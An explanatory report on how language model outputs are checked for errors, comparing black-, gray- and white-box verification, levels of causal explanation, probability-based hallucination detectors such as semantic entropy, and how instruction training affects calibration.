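# Black-box, gray-box and white-box verification of language model outputs, and what each can say about why an output is wrong

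## What a checker can see of a model, and what counts as explaining an error

A large language model is a neural network with billions of numerical parameters, which developers adjust until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. People use it to answer questions, solve problems and write code. A model may invent a date of birth, apply arithmetic operations in the wrong order or cite a document that does not exist, and its answer will read as fluently as a correct one. Output verification is the attempt to catch such errors automatically, answer by answer or step by step.

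Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, distinguish three ways to check a model's output. Black-box methods use the output text and the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of it. Gray-box methods use the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. White-box methods trace how some of those numbers produced others. The researchers claim that probabilities and activations can reveal an error but not why the computation failed, and that tracing can begin to explain why. Their own method judges a reasoning step by the structure of the computation behind it. Both "why" and "white-box" can mean several things, so testing the claim requires care with these terms.

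### How a model turns text into probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides the process of generating an answer into separate operations. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, the network computes a score for every token that might come next, a selection rule picks one, and the program adds it to the history and converts it to readable characters. Every step after tokenising repeats for each new token until the answer ends.

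The network begins its scoring by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector it receives. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model that Zhao and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 numbers per token. Almost none of these numbers means anything to a person on its own.

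The network uses its last hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, giving a token with logit ℓᵢ the probability pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Suppose that after "7 × 8 =" only the tokens 56, 54 and 63 were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here 56. Many systems instead pick a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Such a system would print a wrong product about a third of the time, even though 56 has the highest logit.

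The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. This is the chance that the model writes exactly those words, not the chance that they are true. If a correct answer can be phrased in a dozen equally good ways, each phrasing can have a low probability.

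A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, often because the prompt asks it to work step by step. Boman describes it as feedback because each reasoning token is added to the history that every later pass through the network conditions on. The written steps can give the model additional computation and a place to keep intermediate results, but they can also contain mistakes, and the later computation may not depend on what the steps say.

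### Three kinds of access and their rival names

A black-box check uses the tokens a model outputs and their logits or probabilities. The simplest version treats a low probability for the most likely token as a warning.

A gray-box check examines the model's hidden states, most commonly with a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states from answers already marked right or wrong, then fits a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the mark from the hidden state. The probe doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced that state.

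White-box checks are meant to give that account. The researcher breaks the network into components, estimates how much each contributed to the others and to the output, and often tests the estimate with an intervention, which means changing one internal value, letting the rest of the computation run, and seeing whether the output changes. Zhao and colleagues replace each MLP block with a transcoder, a substitute trained to do roughly the same computation through a few active features. A feature is a learned component that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. They then link the features into an attribution graph, whose weighted arrows estimate how much one feature contributed to another.

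Hidden states and traces require much the same permission, since the checker needs a copy of the model to run. In this usage, gray-box and white-box methods differ in their analysis. Other researchers sort methods by permission, so their labels differ. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that compares 16 detectors of false or unsupported output, call a method black-box if it uses the text alone, gray-box if it uses probabilities, and white-box if it uses hidden states. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, use the same labels and give a commercial reason for separating gray-box from white-box: companies that sell access to a model commonly return token probabilities, while internal states are normally open only to someone who hosts the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) also classes next-token distributions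 as graybox, but notes that some providers return only the top few probabilities.

A third convention comes from AI auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes both activations and probabilities as grey-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does the same.

| What the check uses | Zhao and colleagues | Li and colleagues; Wilson and Akrout | *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* |
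|---|---|---|---|
| Output text only | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| Token probabilities | black-box | gray-box | grey-box |
| Hidden states | gray-box | white-box | grey-box |
| Causal links between components | white-box | white-box | white-box |

The rest of this report uses Zhao and colleagues' terms, because their claim cannot be expressed in the other vocabularies. Li and colleagues find that richer access raises the best achievable detection performance but does not guarantee robust gains. Their "white-box" detectors use hidden states and similar internal signals, so the finding is about what this report calls gray-box methods, and it does not test tracing.

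### Verification, faithfulness and proof

In this literature, verification means deciding whether an output is right. Li and colleagues write it as a function that takes a question and an answer and should return 0 if the answer is truthful and 1 if it is a hallucination, meaning fluent content without a basis in fact. Zhao and colleagues apply the same yes-or-no judgment to individual steps in a chain of thought.

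Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct. A model might retrieve 56 directly and write a correct derivation that played no part in producing it, which makes the reasoning correct but unfaithful. It might also write "7 × 8 = 54" and use the 54 to reach a wrong total, which makes the reasoning wrong but faithful. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that text a model has emitted need not work as a variable in its later computation. Boman proposes testing this directly by giving the model the same problem with its own reasoning, correct reasoning, slightly corrupted reasoning and irrelevant text of equal length in turn, and comparing the final answers. If the corruption doesn't change the answer, the answer probably did not come from the written steps.

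One response is to design the system so that the written steps determine the answer. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train models to write an executable graph of operations instead of free prose, and a program runs the graph to obtain the answer. This establishes where the final number came from, but why the model wrote that graph instead of a better one still needs explaining.

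Formal proof is stronger than either of these. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) describes model checking, in which an algorithm determines whether every possible execution of a mathematical model of a system satisfies an exact specification of the intended behaviour. A probe that scores one answer gives only a statistical judgement about that answer, and most of what people ask language models has no exact specification to check against.

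Proof can also fall short of explanation. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, observe that model checking yields "knowledge that" a system meets or fails its specification, together with a certificate or a failing example, but usually little understanding of why. A system can even meet a specification vacuously. For example, the rule "every request is eventually granted" holds in a circuit that never receives a request. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites engineers at IBM who found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Even certainty that an error exists does not explain it, so better detection alone does not provide an explanation. The complaint that Zhao and colleagues make about probes therefore has a precedent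 in a field with far stronger guarantees.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each output a score, and a higher score should mean that an error is more likely. If a checker flags every output that scores at or above some threshold, the true positive rate, or recall, is the share of errors it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

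For a handful of outputs, you can compute the AUROC by counting pairs. If two errors have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct outputs have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one error and one correct output. The error at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct outputs, and the error at 0.4 scores higher than all but the one at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

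AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so it can make a detector look much better than it is. Zhao and colleagues therefore report two more figures. The AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of flagged outputs that are errors. The false positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR@95, is the share of correct outputs that a checker wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch at least 95% of the errors. The example has only two errors, so the checker must catch both. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.4, which also flags the correct output at 0.6. That is one of three correct outputs, so the FPR@95 is 1/3. Precision is 1 when the checker has caught the first error and 2/3 when it has caught both. The usual stepwise calculation averages these to give an AUPR of 5/6, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence.

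If there were a hundred correct outputs at each of those three scores and still only two errors, the AUROC would stay at 5/6 and the FPR@95 at one third. But catching the second error would now bring a hundred false alarms, so precision at that point would fall to 2/102 and the AUPR to about 0.51. Real data look more like this second case. In the datasets that Zhao and colleagues built, wrong steps make up 0.2% of the steps in true-or-false logic problems, 1.2% in arithmetic and 6.6% in school word problems. Chance level for AUPR is roughly the share of errors, so a value of 0.05 would be far below chance on a balanced dataset but about four times chance on the arithmetic one.

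All of these figures depend on the responses having been correctly labeled right or wrong, so we can understand a detector only as well as we understand the labels used to score it. Li and colleagues got their labels from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which compared each response with reference answers.

### Five levels of explanation

Software engineers had to decide what counts as finding the cause of a failure long before interpretability researchers did. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) distinguishes defects, infections and failures. A defect is a mistake in the code. When the program executes it under the right conditions, it produces an infection, which is a wrong value in the program's state. The infection may spread through later states and cause a failure that a user can see, or a later operation may mask it. Debugging means tracing this chain back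 from the failure to the defect.

The finding "we know why it went wrong" can stop at very different points along that chain. Five are worth separating:

1. Occurrence: the output is wrong.
2. Location: the error arose at this step of the reasoning, or at this place in the network.
3. Dependence: had this particular thing been different, the error would not have occurred.
4. Mechanism: these operations, in this order, turned the input into the wrong output.
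5. Origin: training produced that mechanism for this reason.

A checker can establish that an error occurred without knowing what caused it. Suppose a library charges 20 cents a day for late books. A book due on 28 February 2024 comes back on 1 March, two days late because 2024 is a leap year, and the program charges 20 cents. The librarian counts the days on a calendar and finds that the charge should be 40 cents. She now knows that the program made an error, but not whether it misread a date, miscounted the days or used the wrong rate.

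A programmer prints the value after every stage. The dates and the rate are right, but the number of days late is 1, which is wrong, so the error arose in the day count. He still doesn't know what caused it. The program keeps a table of month lengths, so he changes the entry for February from 28 to 29 and runs the same loan again. The charge comes out at 40 cents, which is correct. He now knows, without reading the code that uses the table, that the failure depended on that entry.

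When he does read the code, he finds that it converts each date into a day of the year by adding up the preceding months, and then subtracts. It turns 1 March into day 60 when it should be 61, subtracts 59 for 28 February, and gets 1. Knowing this mechanism lets him make predictions that the experiment alone did not support. Loans that run across the end of February in a leap year will go wrong, while loans that fall wholly within March will come out right, because both dates are off by the same amount. He can't tell from the code why the table has no provision for leap years. Perhaps the programmer wrote it in 2023 and tested it on that year's loans, but finding out requires the program's history.

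A checker can locate an error by observation, but must experiment to show what the error depends on. Zeller defines a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred, and points out that by this definition the electricity supply causes every software failure. He therefore looks for the smallest difference between the run that failed and the closest possible run that did not. Observing a run provides facts, and comparing runs reveals anomalies, but only an experiment can show that an anomaly is a cause.

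Baier and colleagues summarise Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's more formal definition of a cause, which has three conditions. First, the supposed cause and the effect both occurred, as the 28 in the table and the wrong charge both did. Second, some change to the cause makes the effect disappear, though the full definition allows other variables to change as well. Third, the cause contains nothing superfluous, so "the table listed 28 and the reader's name was Ann" fails. Hardware engineers apply this definition in practice, and they rely on a tool in IBM's RuleBase platform that Chockler describes. When a circuit design fails a check, the tool puts red dots on the signal values in the recorded trace that caused the failure. It uses the trace and the specification but not the design itself, so it shows what the failure depended on without showing the mechanism behind it.

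Tracing an error to its cause is harder in a language model for two reasons. First, Zeller's search for the defect works only if someone can distinguish a sound program state from an infected one. Anyone with a calendar can see that the day count should be 2, but nobody has a specification of what the hidden state at layer 14 should contain. A probe that predicts errors from that layer shows that information about the error is present there, but the error may have arisen much earlier. Second, the faulty mechanism was not written by a programmer but came from the training data and procedure, which even full access to the network does not include. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data and provenance as part of white-box access for inquiries into where a fault came from, and gives the model's owner as the typical investigator who has them. An outside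 researcher with the weights of Llama can trace a run in detail and still lack the records that would show where the mechanism came from.

The levels are ordered by ambition, but reaching a more ambitious one does not strictly require reaching those before it. For example, a developer who removes some training data, retrains the model and sees the error disappear has learned part of the error's origin without learning its mechanism.

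### Why removing an error does not prove its root cause

In the library example, the programmer could have left the table alone and doubled the daily rate to 40 cents. The program would still count one day, but the charge would be correct. This change removes the error every time anyone repeats it on that loan, even though the rate was never wrong. It works only because the program applies the rate after the fault occurs, so changing the rate can cancel the fault's effect.

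Zeller's slogan is "The proof of the error is in the fix", but he adds that a cause need not be an error, and that a change that repairs one failure need not repair related ones. The doubled rate would overcharge every other reader. Even the better intervention, setting February to 29 days, would break the program in 2025. The general repair is a rule for leap years, which a single successful rerun would not reveal.

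Steering is the counterpart of the doubled rate in language models. A researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden states to push the output in some direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a control handle. More evidence is needed to show that the vector corresponds to a variable the model itself uses, because the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may run through a shortcut outside the model's ordinary computation. Boman applies the same caution to his measure, which counts a system as sensitive to an intervention when its average error rate differs before and after. A fall from 30% to 20% shows that the intervention helps, but not that the stage where the researcher intervened is the unique root cause, since the stages interact and any change upstream alters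 everything below it.

Redundancy creates the opposite problem. In an example that Chockler takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, so by the simple test her throw was not a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that neural networks contain many such cases. Many components do similar work, and some attention heads take over when a researcher disables the one that normally acts. A component may therefore have caused an error even if the error remains after a researcher changes that component.

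Halpern and Pearl deal with this by testing whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause under a contingency, such as Billy not throwing. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the candidate cause. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each winning voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6 to 5 win, it is 1. The idea suits redundant networks well, but Chockler notes that the full calculation is intractable for all but very small systems.

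The measured effect of a component also depends on other components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan and Arbour, 2026) examines activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and records the change in the output. The paper shows that this change combines the effect passing through the component with interaction effects that depend on the state of other components. In a well-studied circuit of the older model GPT-2, these interactions made some components look unimportant and others look too important. The distortion is negligible where the model responds almost linearly between the two activations, and it grows as the activations move further apart. Ranking components one at a time can miss mechanisms that appear only when researchers change several together.

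A successful intervention is good evidence that the output depends on what was changed, and reading probabilities or hidden states without intervening cannot replace it. It is also evidence about the mechanism when the researcher had independent grounds for choosing the target, when the same change works on new inputs and leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and when rival interventions fail where the proposed mechanism implies they should.

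## Invented answers to factual questions, detected from output probabilities

Checking the probabilities that a model computed while writing an answer takes less extra computation than gathering any other evidence about that answer. *HACK* (2025) describes, and then challenges, the usual reasoning that a model lacking the knowledge to answer a question will give no single answer much probability. On this reasoning, a system can withhold the answer or pass the question to a person when the probability is spread over several candidates.

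### Four scores from token probabilities

Let pₜ(v) be the probability of token v at position t, ℓₜ(v) its logit, yₜ the token the model printed there, and N the number of tokens in the answer. Four scores recur in this literature. The last column gives their values for the earlier example, in which the tokens 56, 54 and 63 had logits of 2, 1 and 0 after "7 × 8 =".

| Score | Formula | Suspicious when | Example |
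|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | (1/N) Σₜ maxᵥ pₜ(v) | low | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/N) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ)) | high | 1.50 if the model prints 56, 4.09 if it prints 54 |
| Entropy | −(1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v) | high | 0.83 nats |
| Energy | −(1/N) Σₜ T ln Σᵥ exp(ℓₜ(v)/T) | high | −2.41 at T = 1 |

Maximum probability measures how strongly the model favours its most likely token at each position, while perplexity uses the probability of the token it printed. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.41, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1.41 tokens. Li and colleagues use the perplexity formula in the table. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024), from which Zhao and colleagues took their versions of these scores, uses the most likely token instead and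 leaves out the exponential. Under greedy decoding, the two versions rank answers identically.

Entropy depends on the whole distribution and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.6. If one other token has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If forty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.15 nats. The maximum probability is 0.6 in both cases.

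Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Adding 10 to all three logits in the example leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged but lowers the energy from −2.41 to −12.41. *E-LANG* (2022), which uses energy to decide whether a small or a large model should handle an input, gives entropy as the average energy of the individual candidates minus the overall energy. In the example, this is −1.58 − (−2.41) = 0.83. The subtraction cancels the level of the logits, which may indicate how familiar an input is. This is the argument for using energy, but training for next-token prediction depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly fix that level. Among the five output-based scores that Zhao and colleagues tried on reasoning steps, energy had the best AUROC on arithmetic (0.76) and school word problems (0.63) but the worst on true-or-false logic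 (0.51).

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies the first three scores to individual steps of medical reasoning. It flags steps using the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation examples.

All four formulas average over tokens, and the average can hide the one token that matters. If a ten-token sentence gives the year a bridge opened, and the year has a probability of 0.3 while the other nine tokens have 0.99, the perplexity is 1.14. It is also 1.14 if all ten tokens have 0.88, although no single token is then in much doubt. Two recent detectors keep more detail. The Calibrated Entropy Score in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the shape of the distribution of token entropies within one answer, including its tail. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models,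 its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that generate many answers. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) treat the 20 highest log-probabilities at each position as a time series and train a network of 5 million parameters to classify it. The network matched or beat a text-based detector with about 30 times as many parameters.

### Low probability from several good wordings

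A model's wording can vary even when its answer stays the same. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris" with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropy over these three strings is 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. A checker that flags high entropy would flag this answer even though all three strings mean the same thing.

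A full sentence scores lower than a single word even when both are right, because the joint probability is a product over tokens. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the log-probability per token, as perplexity does. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. The averaged score also doesn't separate the choice of words from the choice of facts.

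Their own solution is to compute entropy over meanings. Their method has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. GPT-3.5 made this judgment in the main experiments.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and take the entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), over the groups c.

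If the model's owner does not release probabilities, a checker can use the share of samples in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well.

Suppose that five of ten answers about the bridge give 1932, three give 1934 and two give 1930. The groups' shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 1.03 nats. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all gave the same year in different words, which is how the method avoids the Paris problem.

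The researchers tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia (TriviaQA), Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and elementary word problems (SVAMP), with 400 test questions from each. Some of these questions come with passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few errors to study when given them. The models were LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two and Mistral Instruct in one. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. A method that prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the score, had 0.698, and a classifier trained on hidden states had 0.687. The advantage over ungrouped entropy is the easiest to interpret, since grouping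 is the main difference between the two methods. With an AUROC of 0.79, semantic entropy still ranks about one in five pairs of wrong and correct answers in the wrong order.

The method needs extra steps for longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other online coverage, then split the biographies into 150 factual claims. They could not simply regenerate a sentence and compare the versions, because one might describe a person's family and the next a job. Instead, they had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, drew three new answers to each question, and measured the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

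Grouping can also go wrong. In one of their examples, LLaMA 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the score flagged a correct answer. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know, and the samples do not show that.

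### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose instead that all ten answers give 1934, but the bridge opened in 1932. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible score, the same as for ten correct answers. More samples would not reveal the error if they also gave 1934.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could have changed them. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name one mutation of a protein in one sample and a different mutation in the next. Their method was not designed to detect errors that a model absorbed from its training data and repeats every time, which have a different origin but may look the same to the reader.

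Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this exclusion in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a model's wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if fifteen random samples all agree with it in meaning. They compared detectors' performance on self-consistent errors and on other errors, using trivia and school science questions and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
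|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to judge the answer | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |

The drop in the last row follows partly from how Tan and colleagues defined these errors. They selected errors that agree across samples, and semantic entropy measures disagreement across samples. Scores fall below 0.5 because the correct answers in the comparison did not have to agree across samples, so some of them varied more than the errors did. The frequency of these errors depends less on the definition. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that holds for larger models, sampling will miss a growing share of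 the remaining errors. A probe on hidden states also lost accuracy on self-consistent errors, though less than semantic entropy did.

### How later training affects confidence

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into bins by confidence, weighted by bin size. If one bin has 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 75%, and the only other bin has 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50%, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

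Poor calibration does not always harm detection. A model that was 0.1 too confident about every answer would have a worse ECE but the same AUROC, because the ranking of its answers would not change. Detection suffers when right and wrong answers get similar confidences near 1.

A model that has only been pretrained to predict text tends to be well calibrated on short factual answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning, much as semantic entropy does, and compares the share of answers in the largest group with accuracy. Nearly all the pretrained models it covers, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the smallest. On mathematics, they were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned before answering.

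Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and calibration usually gets worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction training. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error by 13.1%. Formatting the question as a chat, which is how most people use these models, added another 2.7%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the problem to measurement, because developers optimise for accuracy and most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

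The largest effect in this literature comes from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after instruction training. It counted wrong answers whose average token probability (a geometric mean) was at least 0.95. Instruction training raised the count 10 to 35 times, from 38–104 per model to 560–2,061. Confident correct answers also became more common, so these multiples overstate the change a user would notice. The counts imply that about 3% to 4% of near-certain answers were wrong before the training and 10% to 26% after it, which is still a serious loss of reliability for anyone who planned to accept every answer above 0.95.

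Some of Huang and colleagues' other numbers need care. Counts for the same model differ between their tables. Accuracy fell in all five of their pairs, whereas *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that it rose. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy dropped from 0.78 on pretrained models to 0.51 on instruction-trained ones, but Farquhar and colleagues obtained 0.79 on chat and instruction-trained models, and Tan and colleagues more than 0.8 on such models when the errors varied. Huang and colleagues' figure appears in a passage about repeated sampling of confident errors, so it may apply only to those errors.

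A training experiment by Huang and colleagues offers some evidence about where the overconfidence comes from. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a positive constant, and Δ, the margin, measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always rewards a wider margin, even on questions the model has no information about. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with and without a cap on the margin. After eight passes through the data, the uncapped version made 2,409 confident errors and the capped version 1,559. After a single pass the difference was only 39 errors out of 1,630, so the cap mattered mainly under prolonged training.

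Detection is also harder with models that reason before they answer. Developers train many of them with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics across the models it covers, and finds that this training made them even more confident. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), the token that states the final decision almost always had a probability extremely close to 1, whether or not the decision was correct. This is probably because the written reasoning has already reached the decision and the token only copies it. Any doubt would have to show up in the reasoning itself or in disagreement between separate attempts.

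### A detector that uses the names of the candidates

Every score so far uses the probabilities but ignores which tokens they belong to. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" and another that splits it between "big" and "huge". The probabilities can be identical, but the content of the answer is in doubt only in the first case. The access that the paper's title calls gray-box is black-box in this report's terms.

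Goldshtein and colleagues' detector, GURI, needs only one generated answer. At each position it takes the ten most likely tokens with their probabilities. It splits each candidate into pieces with a tokeniser shared by all models and identifies each piece by a fixed random vector. A small network combines these vectors with the candidate's probability, and a larger one processes the whole sequence and outputs the probability that the answer is right. They trained GURI on about 8,000 labelled answers for each model and set of questions. They compared it with LOS-Net, a trained detector that uses the same probabilities without the identifying vectors, and with the best simple average, minimum or maximum of the token probabilities.

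| AUROC | Best simple score, three open models | LOS-Net, three open models | GURI, three open models | LOS-Net, GPT-4.1 | GURI, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions with passages | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The tags improved the result in all nine combinations of open model and question set, and in two of three for GPT-4.1. However, the detector may not work as the "big" and "huge" example suggests. The tags are random, so "big" is no closer to "huge" than to "small", and the detector cannot recognise a paraphrase by its meaning. It has to learn from labelled answers which candidates tend to accompany errors. When Goldshtein and colleagues replaced the random tags with vectors from a trained model, in which related words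 lie close together, the mean score fell in all nine combinations. The tags of the tokens that the model did not choose mattered most. A version of the detector without the names of the chosen tokens did as well as the full detector or slightly better.

The labels may also have helped the detector that uses candidate tokens. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so a refusal normally counted as an error. A detector that uses the tokens could pick up signs of a refusal more easily than one that uses only numbers.

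A version trained on one open model's answers usually worked on another's, and beat LOS-Net in 17 of 18 transfers. When the model stayed the same, it also transferred between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with an average AUROC of 0.73. Transfers to or from Natural Questions averaged 0.53, barely above chance. Natural Questions included a passage to read and the other two datasets did not, so the result does not show whether the topic or the format caused the drop.

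### Which commercial models return probabilities

Goldshtein and colleagues cite OpenAI's and Google's interface documentation, consulted on 25 September 2026, to show that token probabilities are available. They obtained ten candidates per position from GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, but note that not every commercial interface provides such data. GPT-4.1 is no longer among the leading models, and newer ones may not return the same information. Access can also change quickly: GPT-4 returned no probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time their paper came out.

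Even when a company returns probabilities, some scores cannot be computed exactly. Entropy over ten candidates only approximates entropy over a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens. Energy cannot be computed at all, because the absolute values of the logits cannot be recovered from probabilities. Goldshtein and colleagues used the full vocabulary to standardise candidate scores for their open models, but had only the ten returned values for GPT-4.1. Discrete semantic entropy can be computed from text alone, but it requires generating and comparing about ten answers per question.

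### What a score says about cause

A high score means that several continuations had substantial probability. In the bridge example, the score of 1.03 nats shows that 1934 and 1930 had substantial probability as well as 1932. The score does not show which year is wrong, since it would be the same if the correct year were in the smallest group. It also does not show why the model gave probability to a wrong year. The model may have seen too little about the bridge, or its training data may have contained two dates. The question might also be ambiguous between the start of traffic and the official ceremony, in which case there may be no error.

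Scores for individual tokens can indicate which part of a sentence is uncertain. If entropy jumps at the year and stays low elsewhere, a fact-checker knows to check the year first. The scores don't show where in the network the uncertainty came from.

Sampling goes a little further because it is a small experiment, in which the checker holds the model and the question fixed and changes the random draw. If the answer about sotorasib changes, that error depended on the draw, so the draw passes the simple test for a cause. But it is a cause in much the same sense as the electricity supply in Zeller's example. The draw could only produce the wrong answer because the model had already given that answer a substantial probability, and sampling does not show why it had.

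A low uncertainty score is even less informative about the cause of an error, but experimenting on the input can again help. *HACK* first checks whether a model consistently answers a direct question correctly. If it does, *HACK* rewords the question without changing its meaning and looks for wrong answers given with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found such errors consistently across models and datasets. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.98 may therefore come from a model that cannot produce the fact under any wording, or from one that produces it readily when asked differently. The score is the same in both cases, but rewording the question distinguishes them and shows that the second error depended on the prompt.

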